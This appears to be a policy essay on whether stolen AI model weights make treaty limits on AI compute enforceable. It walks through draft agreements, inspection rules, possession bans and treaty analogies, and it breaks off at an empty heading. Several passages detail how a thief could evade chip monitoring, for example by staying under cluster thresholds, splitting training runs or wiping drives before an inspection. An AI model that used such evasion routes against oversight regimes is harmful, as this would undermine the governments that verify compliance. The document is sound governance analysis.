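# Whether stolen AI models make international limits on AI compute and capability unenforceable

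## The argument and the terms it uses

Several research groups have drafted international agreements that would keep the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) within agreed limits, much as arms-control treaties limit warheads. None is in force. Building a leading AI system takes an enormous amount of computing on specialised chips that few companies can make, so the drafts would all have inspectors count the chips and check what their owners do with them. But a finished AI system is a file, and someone who copies it out of a laboratory has the system without changing the inspectors' count. The objection is that such limits are therefore unenforceable as long as laboratories cannot prevent this theft. The reply is that the file is useless without chips to run it, and chips are hard to get.

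### What a thief would take

An AI model of the current kind consists of a very long list of numbers, its weights, and a much shorter description of how to combine them, its architecture. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the length of the list at hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers. (Their paper is a draft treaty with commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, which wants a halt to the development of AI that surpasses humans at every mental task.)

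A program sets the model's weights during training. It shows the model examples, measures how far its output is off, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, over and over. Pre-training does this from scratch on a huge body of general data. Post-training is any further training of a model that already exists. It includes fine-tuning on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program rewards success.

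Inference is the use of the finished model. The chips combine a user's question with the weights to produce an answer, and the weights don't change. A user can get better results from the same weights by using more computing at this stage, for instance by letting the model reason at length before it answers. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this "inference-time scaling".

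A model's weights hold everything that training achieved, so whoever obtains a copy doesn't need to train the model. According to RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, training GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, took thousands of chip-years of computing and a reported $78 million, while producing a thousand tokens (about 750 words) took less than half a cent of computing. At that price, the training budget would pay for the model to write about twelve trillion words. Prices have changed since, but the gap between the cost of training and the cost of use is what makes weights worth stealing. RAND found that a thief who has the weights needs only chips for inference and the model's architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights and which the thief might work out from their structure.

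RAND put the size of a model's files in the terabytes and considered this helpful to defenders, because a transfer that large is easier to notice. That much data still fits on a few ordinary hard drives. A leak occurs when a copy leaves the developer's control, either through theft or because the developer publishes it, and nobody can recall the copies afterward.

### Why inspectors would count chips

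The unit for the amount of computing in a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. The unit for the speed of hardware is the H100-equivalent, the speed of one H100, a chip that the US company Nvidia makes for AI. Scher and colleagues set it at 989 trillion operations per second. The two units are linked by simple multiplication:

$$C = N \times s \times u \times t$$

Here $C$ is the FLOP in the run, $N$ the number of chips, $s$ the speed of each chip, $u$ the share of that speed the engineers achieve, and $t$ the time in seconds. A thousand H100s running at half their rated speed perform about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations in a hundred days, close to the figure Scher and colleagues list for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. An agreement can limit $C$ (a training-run cap) or $N$ (a chip-stock cap). Inspectors who know $N$ at a site also know how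 large a run the site could have done.

People fear what AI models can do. Scher and colleagues would rather limit that directly, but nobody can reliably predict it before training, so they limit computing instead. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language 2026 account of verification methods, describes training compute as a useful but imperfect proxy for capability.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, makes the case for counting chips. Advanced AI requires chips, large collections of them are easy to detect, and inspectors can measure them. A state can also keep them from others. Production is concentrated, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. A file of model weights has hardly any of these properties. It fits on a drive small enough to carry in a bag, its owner still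 has it after someone steals a copy, and factory output doesn't limit the number of copies.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, made the same choice by ruling out the alternatives. Inspectors could in principle keep accounts of electricity, but it has too many other uses. They could try to do the same for stored data or algorithms, but these take up so little space that searching for them would be far more intrusive.

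### The argument in six steps

A party to an agreement is a state that has joined it, and any other state is a non-party.

1. Inspectors verify the limits by counting the parties' chips and checking how much training the parties do on them.
2. Such a count can catch a model only while somebody is training it. A model that a laboratory trained before the agreement, or with permission under it, has already passed.
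3. A leak produces another copy without any training. No chips change hands, and no FLOP go into any register.
4. Whoever holds the copy can run it, or extend it by post-training, on far fewer chips than the original training took. A group of chips that small may escape registration and monitoring altogether, which makes it an undeclared cluster.
5. So every developer can comply on paper while a thief holds the very capability that the parties wanted to contain.
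6. Therefore, as long as thieves can get at the weights, limits on computing and capability are unenforceable.

The early steps are well supported. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing legal thresholds, including the one in the European Union's AI Act, and finds that they all attach duties to training compute and none to inference. These are laws rather than treaties, but treaty drafters have mostly started with training compute too. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their framework concentrates on preventing training. They write that if a model already exists that could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, governments must also control inference, which would be more invasive.

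*Beyond Training* also bears on the fourth step. It takes from Pistillo and Villalobos a list of four ways to get leading capabilities while staying under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, or using more compute for inference. All four are easier for someone who starts with good weights. Some companies publish their weights, so others can start from them without stealing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes how countries without the hardware to train a model download small published ones and adapt them on ordinary servers. This gets them only partly around the hardware barrier, because these models are smaller, to suit the machines available.

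The fifth step assumes that a model worth stealing exists. A thief may get a complete dangerous model if the agreement comes late or lets a licensed laboratory go further than everyone else. If the agreement stops training well below the dangerous level, and no dangerous model predates it, a thief gets only a head start on building one.

It also matters who steals the model. A party to the agreement that steals a model from another party and hides the copy is breaking its own commitments, and inspectors have rights on its territory. A state outside the agreement has made no commitments and does not have to admit inspectors. A criminal group cannot join the agreement, though it operates in some state's territory.

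### The reply

Defenders of chip-based limits can accept the first three steps of the argument and begin their objection at the fourth. A thief needs chips to run the stolen model, many chips to run many copies at once, and still more to improve it by post-training. Pre-training a successor would take as many chips as it takes any other developer. On this view, a leak gives the thief the weights but leaves the lack of chips as an obstacle.

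The other is strong because chips are expensive and very few companies supply them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list the bottlenecks: one company makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, three make the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic. They conclude that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored building, and that governments could stop production if this failed. Scher and colleagues apply the same reasoning to weights that are already public. They write that it is not feasible to prevent people from using these weights, but it is feasible to prevent large modifications through post-training.

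The disagreement is therefore largely about how many chips it takes to do serious harm. The reply holds up well if it takes many thousands, since that many are hard to buy quietly or hide, but it is weak if a few dozen are enough. Baker and colleagues designed their verification methods for the use of thousands of chips over several months, and they acknowledge that leading models may not need deployment on that scale to be dangerous.

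The number of chips needed is also falling. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a Stanford estimate that the price of inference at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A thief running one particular large model does not get that whole reduction, because the estimate tracks the price of reaching a fixed level of performance by any means, including newer and smaller models. MIRI's *Summary* points out that most chips that can run AI can also train it, so a cluster the thief assembled for inference is also a small training cluster.

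The two camps partly agree, because supporters of a treaty also count on secure laboratories for at least some policies. MIRI, which favours strict limits, thinks that some policies would require monitoring every copy of a deployed model, and that this may be feasible if developers can secure the weights from theft in a small number of data centres.

### Three meanings of "unenforceable"

People who say that a limit cannot be enforced may mean any of three failures. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from a research group at Oxford, defines verifiability as the extent to which states can determine whether other states are complying, so a lack of verifiability is only one of the three.

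Violations may go undetected. For stolen weights, the relevant evidence is how the smallest cluster that inspectors or intelligence agencies can find compares with the size a thief needs, how many existing chips have unknown owners, and how likely the laboratory is to notice the theft. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the inspectors' job into watching declared chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They argue that the search for hidden chips breaks down first as the number needed for a violation shrinks. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational violator picks the route with the lowest chance of discovery, so a regime is about as good as its weakest part.

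How much undetected cheating makes a limit worthless is a political question, not a technical one. In the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks, according to a commentary in War on the Rocks, the number of inspections each side proposed reflected a political judgment about how much uncertainty its government should accept. The resulting treaty did not cover underground tests, which would have required intrusive inspections.

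Detection may also work and come too late. A shop has an excellent alarm, the police arrive in twenty minutes, and the burglar needs five. Breakout time is the time a violator needs from starting the prohibited effort to reaching the prohibited capability, and enforcement of this kind succeeds only if

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{breakout}}$$

A theft shortens the time a violator needs, because it removes the months of pre-training that would have given the other parties time to react. The relevant evidence is how long post-training takes on a modest cluster, how quickly inspectors could confirm a suspicion, and how fast governments have acted on such findings before. Research on verification mostly does not cover how governments would respond to a violation. Baker and colleagues exclude enforcement and note that nuclear inspection is also separate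 from enforcement, since the International Atomic Energy Agency reports suspected breaches to the UN Security Council, which then has to decide what to do. Koopmanschap and Barten say they did not analyse the response to a detected violation.

Finally, the limits may no longer prevent the danger even if everyone obeys them, because people can do harm with models that have already leaked. Better inspection would not help in this case, since nobody is breaking the rules. The relevant evidence is how much harm someone can do with a leaked model on a handful of chips, how far extra inference or light post-training can replace the training that the agreement forbids, and how often leading models leak.

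Limits can also lose their effect without any theft. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given capability fall threefold each year, so after three years a fixed cap would allow capabilities that originally needed 27 times as much compute. Their draft therefore restricts research as well as training. Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime could hold back a particular capability indefinitely, and they see the purpose of verification as monitoring the newest capabilities while governments prepare defences. By that standard, a limit that eventually fails may still have been useful, and the damage from a leak is the lost preparation time.

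## What draft agreements count, and where a stolen model falls

Governments can act against a thief only for what their agreement forbids. Under the draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, someone could copy a leading model and run it on a small cluster without breaching any of the articles on training, chips or inspections. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would make it illegal to hold such a model at all.

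### The limits in the MIRI draft

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets up an Executive Council, whose first two members are the United States and China, and a Coalition Technical Body, which coordinates the inspections. The rules for training depend on the size of the run:

- Above $10^{24}$ FLOP, parties may not train a model.
- Above $10^{23}$ FLOP, they may not post-train one.
- Above $10^{22}$ FLOP, they must report a run before it starts and give inspectors access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing, on site, and the developer may use only techniques from an approved list.
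- Below $10^{22}$ FLOP, developers need no approval.

The Technical Body can make exceptions, for instance for medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

The top limit is slightly below the $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues expect models below the limit to be harmless with the algorithms of that time, and they wanted a margin for algorithmic progress. They added the limit on post-training because a ban on new training does not cover existing models. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP by mid-2025. Any amount of further training on a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training.

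To make the limits verifiable, parties would have 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and move it into a facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 US dollars in 2025, so the rule would not affect hobbyists. A cluster that size would take about a week to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP and two years to reach $10^{24}$. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory and check on site that registered chips are not doing prohibited training. Parties would also stop research that makes training much more efficient.

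### A stolen model under these articles

Suppose that, after the agreement takes effect, somebody copies the weights of a leading model that a company in a party state had already trained with $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The company itself may keep the model and continue selling access to it, because Article IV limits only new training. Scher and colleagues want people to be able to keep using existing services such as ChatGPT.

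| What the thief does | Article | Breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the weights and keeps them | none | no |
| Runs the model on up to 16 H100-equivalents | V | no |
| Runs it on a larger cluster without registering the cluster | V | yes, whatever the chips are doing |
| Runs it in a registered data centre | VII | no, if the operator describes the work truthfully |
| Post-trains it with up to $10^{22}$ FLOP | IV | no |
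| Post-trains it with $10^{22}$ to $10^{23}$ FLOP | IV | yes, without the inspectors' approval |
| Post-trains it with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP | IV | yes |
| Uses it to find much better training methods | VIII | yes |
| Uses it to attack computer networks | none | no |

The last row would change if the stolen model were a superintelligence, because Article I forbids anyone to deploy one. Article II defines a superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, so a model can be very dangerous without meeting the definition.

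Article I also comes closest to covering the theft itself. It bars parties from activities "that materially advance toward ASI as described in this Agreement" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). A lawyer could argue that stealing a leading model is a material advance. But "as described in this Agreement" refers to the later articles, which describe training, chips and research, and none of these restricts who may hold a finished model. The gap might be closed without a new treaty, since Article II lets the Technical Body elaborate the list of dangerous activities, subject to a veto by either country. Until that happened, an employee who reported the theft could not rely on the protection for people who report violations, and would instead have to show that the theft posed a serious risk of human extinction.

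Nobody keeps a record of a model's copies like the one kept for chips. A chip's owner has to register it, give 14 days' notice before moving it, and treat it as a working chip even after it breaks, until the Technical Body has certified its destruction.

The draft's information security rules mainly protect developers from the inspectors. Inspectors may not carry storage devices out of a training site, they see training data only under supervision, and the Technical Body has to keep its own systems secure. Articles I to XII do not require developers to guard their weights. In one respect the draft increases the risk of theft, because the Technical Body can ask for a copy of any model whose training it monitors, including the finished version. Apart from the exceptions, though, these models are below $10^{24}$ FLOP, and the thief in this example wants the larger one.

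The thief can own two standard servers without registering them, because at eight H100s each they total exactly 16. The draft gives three such servers in one building as one example of a cluster that must be registered. A thief who wants more chips could spread them over several sites, but the definition of a cluster also covers chips in different places if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they "are networked to perform workloads together". This wording suits training, in which the chips constantly exchange intermediate results, but separate copies of a finished model can work with no link between them. It is unclear whether twenty copies at twenty sites "perform workloads together" if they divide up a job and send each other text messages, and the Technical Body would have to decide.

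A state that stole the model could also run it openly in a registered data centre, where inspectors check for training runs. They might ask the operator to declare what the chips are doing, then rerun part of the work to see whether the results match. An operator who had named a different model could fail that test, but the breach would be the false declaration. Article VII does not make the origin of the weights a reason to stop the chips.

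In this example, the $10^{22}$ FLOP that the thief can use for post-training without permission is 0.25% of the compute used in the original training. A thief might stop and restart training to get more, and claim never to have exceeded the limit, because the definitions in Article II refer to the FLOP of a training run and do not specify whether successive runs on the same model are added together. The allowance also covers small-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of another. Inspectors would see the training data, and have a chance to notice where it came from, only if the training used more than $10^{22}$ FLOP.

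A thief who uses the model to research better training methods does breach Article VIII. However, inspectors would check for banned research by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Because these checks focus on people, a model running on two servers would not be among the researchers being tracked.

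The response to the theft depends heavily on who the thief is. Each party must prevent illegal training by anyone on its territory, so a host state would be in breach if a criminal group carried out a large training run there, but not if the group only stole a model. Parties would withhold chips from states outside the agreement, and Article XII allows sabotage and even military strikes against them as a last resort. The article requires credible evidence that the target is trying to develop or deploy superintelligence, and possession of a stolen model may or may not be enough to show that.

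Theft between the two leading members is the most awkward case. A challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site, needs the consensus of the Executive Council. With only the United States and China on the council, either can block an inspection of its own territory. The draft also permits some espionage. Parties may use satellites, intercepted signals and "cyber" capabilities to check on each other, and they promise not to interfere with these efforts. A government whose hackers are found in a foreign laboratory's computers could claim they were looking for illegal training. The draft requires such methods to respect international law, but it does not distinguish verification from theft.

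### What the drafters concede

The commentary on these articles does not mention theft, but several of its concessions apply to a stolen model. Once copies have spread, the stolen model is in the same position as a model with public weights, for which Scher and colleagues aim only to prevent large modifications. While a single group has it, governments can at least hope to find that group.

They also write that it is much easier to verify whether someone is creating a new model than to verify that an existing one is not doing something dangerous. With the methods of 2025, training needs far faster links between chips than inference does. Inspectors could therefore fit a data centre with slow cables so that it can run models but not train them. There is no comparable way to tell a dangerous request from a harmless one. Many AI companies monitor what their users ask for, for instance to catch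 people who want help with biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues are unsure how comprehensive this monitoring is. It also can't detect what a thief does with a private copy of a model, because those requests don't go through the company.

In August 2025 they considered the problem manageable because existing models did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence just by running. They warn that checking will get harder and more expensive as long as capabilities keep growing, and might become impossible. They propose stopping early, before any model requires controls on inference, which this draft is not designed to provide. A model that can automate much of AI research would already require such controls.

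Scher and colleagues have two more worries about small clusters. First, new methods might get much more out of inference or fine-tuning, which they call a major risk to the agreement. They see early signs of a shift in OpenAI's o-series, models that spend more computing on reasoning before they answer. A thief with few chips can still run inference and fine-tuning. Second, inspectors may not find small clusters. Scher and colleagues consider data centres with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about 1,000 and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Their limit of 16 is far below the sizes they are confident about, and they say the Technical Body may have to lower it to 8.

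A defender of the draft can answer that it is meant to prevent superintelligence, not every misuse of AI. A thief who has 16 chips and can add a quarter of one per cent to the training may never build superintelligence. This answer gets weaker with every year that governments wait, because the models available to steal get better.

The draft leaves most of the detail on monitoring to technical work by others, including the reports by Baker and colleagues and by the Oxford group, and a 2024 report by Scher and Thiergart. Better monitoring methods would help inspectors apply the articles, but they can't supply a rule about stolen copies where the treaty has none. They may also depend on security that has already failed once a model is stolen, since MIRI's condition for monitoring every copy of a deployed model was that the weights stay safe in a few data centres.

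### A ban on the model itself

Miotti set the main threshold at the same number, $10^{24}$ FLOP, but would prohibit much more. Parties would ban the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of any system above the threshold, by civilians and armed forces alike. In the example, the stolen copy would be illegal as soon as the thief had it, regardless of how many chips were involved. The company's own copy would also be illegal, because the treaty has no exemption for older models and their developers would have to give them up.

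This text mentions security only for systems between $10^{21}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, which would be legal under regulation. Miotti gives information security requirements as one example of a safeguard that states might impose on developers and users. That is consistent, because nobody is supposed to have a larger model that would need guarding. But the articles on obligations and monitoring do not explain how anyone would establish, during the transition, that a developer had kept no copy of a larger model, or that a thief had not taken one the year before.

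The means of checking do not match the ban either, because they cover chips and the ban covers weights, much as in the later draft. States would report the amount and location of their large concentrations of advanced hardware. They would negotiate later about independent inspections, which would look for hidden facilities and for hardware that someone is using to *develop* a prohibited system. States would also have to rehearse how to stop a dangerous model from spreading. The example in Article IV is to withdraw access through the API, the interface by which customers send requests to a developer's model, but a thief who has the weights does not need the API.

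Miotti expects parties to lower the thresholds at the yearly review as algorithms improve. If a treaty limits only training, a lower threshold affects future runs, but if it bans possession, the change also outlaws models that people acquired legally. The holders of those copies may be numerous and unknown.

### What governments have agreed so far

No agreement of this kind was in force in late November 2026. In September, the United States and China held what Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called their first AI dialogue. A few days later, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and another round of the dialogue in November. President Trump told reporters that day that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to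 open it up" to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Stephen Wu, who founded an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether the text defines an "incident" and whether a stolen model would be one. If it is, a government could use the channel to report or deny a theft, which might prevent a crisis, but the channel would not limit what the thief does with the model.

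Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the APEC summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the two sides announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump said that safety measures "at least on a minimal basis" would be good. When a reporter asked what that meant, he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech outlet iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Back in Washington the next day, he announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of what these would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how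 they would apply.

The most specific result concerns military operations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that both presidents want a human involved in any decision to launch a major one. Neither side put this in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding is about how armed forces use a model, so in principle it applies equally to a stolen model, and counting chips would not help anyone check compliance.

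On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. These unilateral export controls don't give either country the right to inspect the other's data centres, and they don't limit American AI training. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, told AFP before the summit that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reported.

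## Limiting possession of frontier models or limiting their training

The MIRI draft limits training, while Miotti's treaty would also ban possession of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Inspectors have a much better chance of detecting training than possession. According to an appendix by Scher and colleagues, a cluster of 100 H100-equivalents needs about 117 days to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP, a cluster of 1,000 needs 12 days, and a cluster of 10,000 needs a little over one day. Each run takes about 11,700 chip-days, so a violator can keep the run short or the cluster small, but not both. By contrast, a copy of a finished model needs no AI chips until someone runs it. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to copy at one gigabit per second, and the drive can then be stored without power.

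### What a possession limit would catch

Unlike a training limit, a possession limit covers copies that someone stole, bought from a thief or downloaded. It also covers everyone who later receives a copy, so a government would have to act against a company on its territory that received a leaked model, even if the theft happened abroad.

A breach of a possession limit also lasts longer than a breach of a training limit. Once a training run ends, investigators have to reconstruct what the chips were doing. Possession continues for as long as the holder keeps the copy, so an employee who has a change of heart five years later can still report an ongoing violation and say which drive the model is on.

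Training limits leave a gap here even without a theft. If a party to the MIRI draft discovers an illegal run, Article IV requires it to report the run and halt it if it is still going. No article covers what happens to the model if the run has already finished. The penalties listed in Article XI include giving up AI hardware but do not mention weights.

A common objection to banning possession of a model is that only outlaws would keep copies. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* replies that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse images despite the same objection. Most people get published weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and a US ban can reach all of these companies. This is a good answer for private holders, since police can make possessing illegal images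 risky without knowing how many exist. But the answer assumes that the government wants to enforce the law, and under a treaty the government itself may be suspected of keeping a banned model.

### What inspectors would be looking for

Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could watch the gates of a former missile factory and weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Inspectors could not rely on vehicle size to find an AI model, because someone could carry it out on a drive in a coat pocket or send it over a network.

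Recognising a forbidden model is also difficult. Miotti's threshold is a number of FLOP, which the file does not reveal. A common rule of thumb estimates the compute of a training run as

$$C \approx 6 \times W \times D$$

where $W$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 70 billion weights reaches $10^{24}$ FLOP after about 2.4 trillion tokens. If its developer stopped at one trillion, the total is $4.2 \times 10^{23}$ and the model is below the threshold. The two files are the same size. Inspectors could ask for the training records, but a thief may not have any. They would do better with a list of named models.

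Some holders of a banned model will not know that they have it. A cloud company may store it in encrypted files that the company cannot read. A small firm may download a model under an unfamiliar name without knowing that it was fine-tuned from a banned one. A ban could punish these holders anyway, or it could apply only to those who knew, but then governments would also claim that they did not know.

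Limiting possession of frontier models also raises a constitutional problem in the United States. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections regardless. A ban on private possession would presumably face at least as strong a challenge as a licensing requirement.

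### Chemical weapons and nuclear tests

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the obvious legal model for a possession limit. Its *Article I*, as published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), forbids states to "develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile or retain" chemical weapons, to transfer them to anyone, or to use them. Each state must also destroy the weapons it owns and any located in places under its jurisdiction or control. Applied to models, this duty would make a government responsible for every copy on every computer in the country, whoever put it there.

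The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to declare their chemical weapons within 30 days of joining and then destroy them. States must also destroy or convert their production plants. Scher and colleagues count 97 declared plants, most of them verifiably destroyed. Inspectors can watch a shell being destroyed and know that it is gone, but the holder of a model can at best prove that one particular disk no longer contains it.

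The Convention relies on challenge inspections to find hidden stocks. These can take place "any time, anywhere" with no right of refusal, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention* by the OPCW, the organisation that carries out the treaty. But someone has to suspect a site before it can be inspected. Chemical weapons programmes can arouse suspicion because they need plants, storage and people trained to handle poison, whereas a stolen model can be kept on a drive in a safe without attracting attention.

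The Convention also defines the offence partly by purpose. States may keep toxic chemicals for research, medicine and protection, according to a summary on the legal database Indian Kanoon. Quantity helps inspectors judge whether a state is honest about its purpose, because a laboratory that tests gas masks needs far less nerve agent than an army does. A government could say that it keeps a rival's model to prepare defences against it, but quantity would not help anyone judge that claim, because one copy is enough for either defensive work or prohibited use.

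Test-ban treaties restrict only the testing of nuclear weapons, so they let states keep their existing warheads. The 1963 treaty prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and a 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground tests at 150 kilotons. The 1974 treaty resembles a cap on training runs because it limits the size of a single event. Other states have a chance to verify compliance with such treaties because a large explosion has effects far from the test site.

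A training cap hinders a thief less than a nuclear test ban does, though. A state that steals a warhead design must still build the weapon, and a test ban stops it from checking that its version works. A stolen model is a copy of one its developer has already tested, so a training cap hinders the thief only if they want to improve the model.

Scher and colleagues caution that a precedent shows governments can adopt a mechanism, but doesn't show that it will work for AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that governments will accept a possession ban even if they can't be certain about hidden stocks. In return, they got the verifiable destruction of many weapons, but a ban on models could not offer verifiable destruction.

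### Models that predate the agreement

A training limit can exempt models that already exist or, as in the MIRI draft, restrict only their further training, but a possession limit has to specify what happens to each of them. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did this for warships by listing the ones to be scrapped in a table. Governments could list models in the same way, and the developers could delete their copies. This might work for a model that never left one company's servers.

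A limit on possession cannot work for models that anyone can download. Alibaba's Qwen family has passed one billion downloads and is the base for roughly 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Not all of these models are large, but a threshold that falls over time would cover more of them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, points out that nobody can recall such models and that users can bypass their safeguards by fine-tuning them.

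So published models need an exemption, and inspectors need a way to recognise them. A developer can compute a short fingerprint from the model file, and an inspector can check a suspicious file against a list of exempt fingerprints. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so fine-tuned versions would all fail the check. If they were exempt too, inspectors would again have to work out where a file came from and how much training it has had.

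Older models that remain secret need a different exemption. An exemption that lets a company keep its model would also cover a thief's copy if it applied to the file, so it would have to name the holder. It also could not depend on when the thief made the copy, because anyone can change the date on a file.

The MIRI draft avoids most of this by relying on hardware. Under Article XV, a state that withdraws must let others certify that it will be unable to deploy systems above the thresholds, which means removing or disabling its large chip clusters. The article does not mention handing over weights, so a state could leave with every model it had acquired but few chips to run them on.

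### Rules in between

Governments could ban the use of certain models without banning possession. The protocol on blinding laser weapons takes roughly this approach. The passage that Scher and colleagues quote prohibits states from using or transferring such lasers, but not from owning them. A use ban would not penalize people who unknowingly have a banned model on their drives, and nobody would have to search for unused copies. It would work tolerably well against commercial services, which have to advertise, but secret use is much harder to prove. A blinded soldier is evidence that someone used a laser, whereas code written by a banned model may look like the work of a permitted one.

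Transfer rules already exist in national law. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American AI company, that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards. The order took effect quickly because one company controlled all access and obeyed. Khawam argues that export controls on published weights can work only at the right chokepoints.

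Earlier rules on the weights themselves had less effect. The Biden administration's export controls covered only closed models, according to the legal journal Just Security. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said in June on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Trump administration was not enforcing them. China has considered similar limits. The Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discussed reports in July that regulators were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls that might cover sending weights abroad.

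Bans on transfer mostly bind the sender, and the victim of a theft has not sent anything. To cover theft, they need a matching ban on receiving models, or a ban on acquiring them by any means, like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Just Security describes a bill by Senator Josh Hawley that would cover both directions by banning exports of AI models to China and imports from it, including open models. The MIRI draft has one such sentence, in Article XIII, which bars parties from gaining access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. But it belongs to the rules for the Technical Body's tests on models trained under the agreement, so applying it to the theft of an older model would be a stretch.

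A third option is to allow possession only at registered sites, as the MIRI draft does for large groups of chips. Inspectors could check who has access to each registered copy and whether the site keeps proper logs, but they could not show that no copies exist elsewhere. The register would simplify the law, because any copy of a listed model outside a registered site would be illegal, whatever the holder's purpose. However, thieves could use the register to find copies, and it could not include published models.

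### A stolen copy that nobody has run

Suppose one party's intelligence service has copied a rival's frontier model onto an offline drive but has never run the model. The rival may legally keep its own copy.

| Rule | Is the service in breach? | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | no | nothing to expose |
| Ban on use | no, until it runs the model | nothing to expose yet |
| Ban on transfer only | no, because the owner transferred nothing | nothing to expose |
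| Ban on acquisition | yes, if the theft came after the agreement | traces in the victim's network, or an informant |
| Ban on possession | yes, for as long as it keeps the copy | an informant, or a spy |
| Possession only at registered sites | yes, unless it registers the drive | an informant, or a spy |

The last column omits chip inspectors because the service has not used any chips. A challenge inspection would not help much either. Under the MIRI draft, the host state has 24 hours to grant access, during which officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. That leaves plenty of time to encrypt or wipe a drive, though hardly enough to hide a thousand chips.

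A ban on acquisition gives the victim the best chance of finding evidence, because it can look for traces on its own computers. These traces may show that someone took data, and perhaps who, but not whether the thief still has it. To prove the case, the victim might also have to reveal how it tracks intruders, which governments are often reluctant to do.

The service would probably claim that it keeps the model for defensive research, and a possession ban with an exception for protective purposes invites this excuse. A registration requirement is stricter, because a service with an honest purpose could have declared the drive. In practice it would not, because declaring the drive would mean admitting the theft.

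If an informant does come forward, the other parties' options depend on the rule. Under a limit on training, the rival could protest the espionage but could not accuse the service of breaking the agreement, and the service could keep the model. Under a possession or registration rule, the other parties could demand that the service give up the drive and penalize it if it refused, but they still could not know whether it had made a second copy.

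## How much hardware a stolen model needs, and what it can do

The number of chips needed to run a stolen model determines whether inspectors have to find a data centre or a couple of servers in a basement. The companies with the strongest models do not publish the models' sizes, so the estimates here start from a model whose size is public and then vary that size.

### Fitting the model into memory

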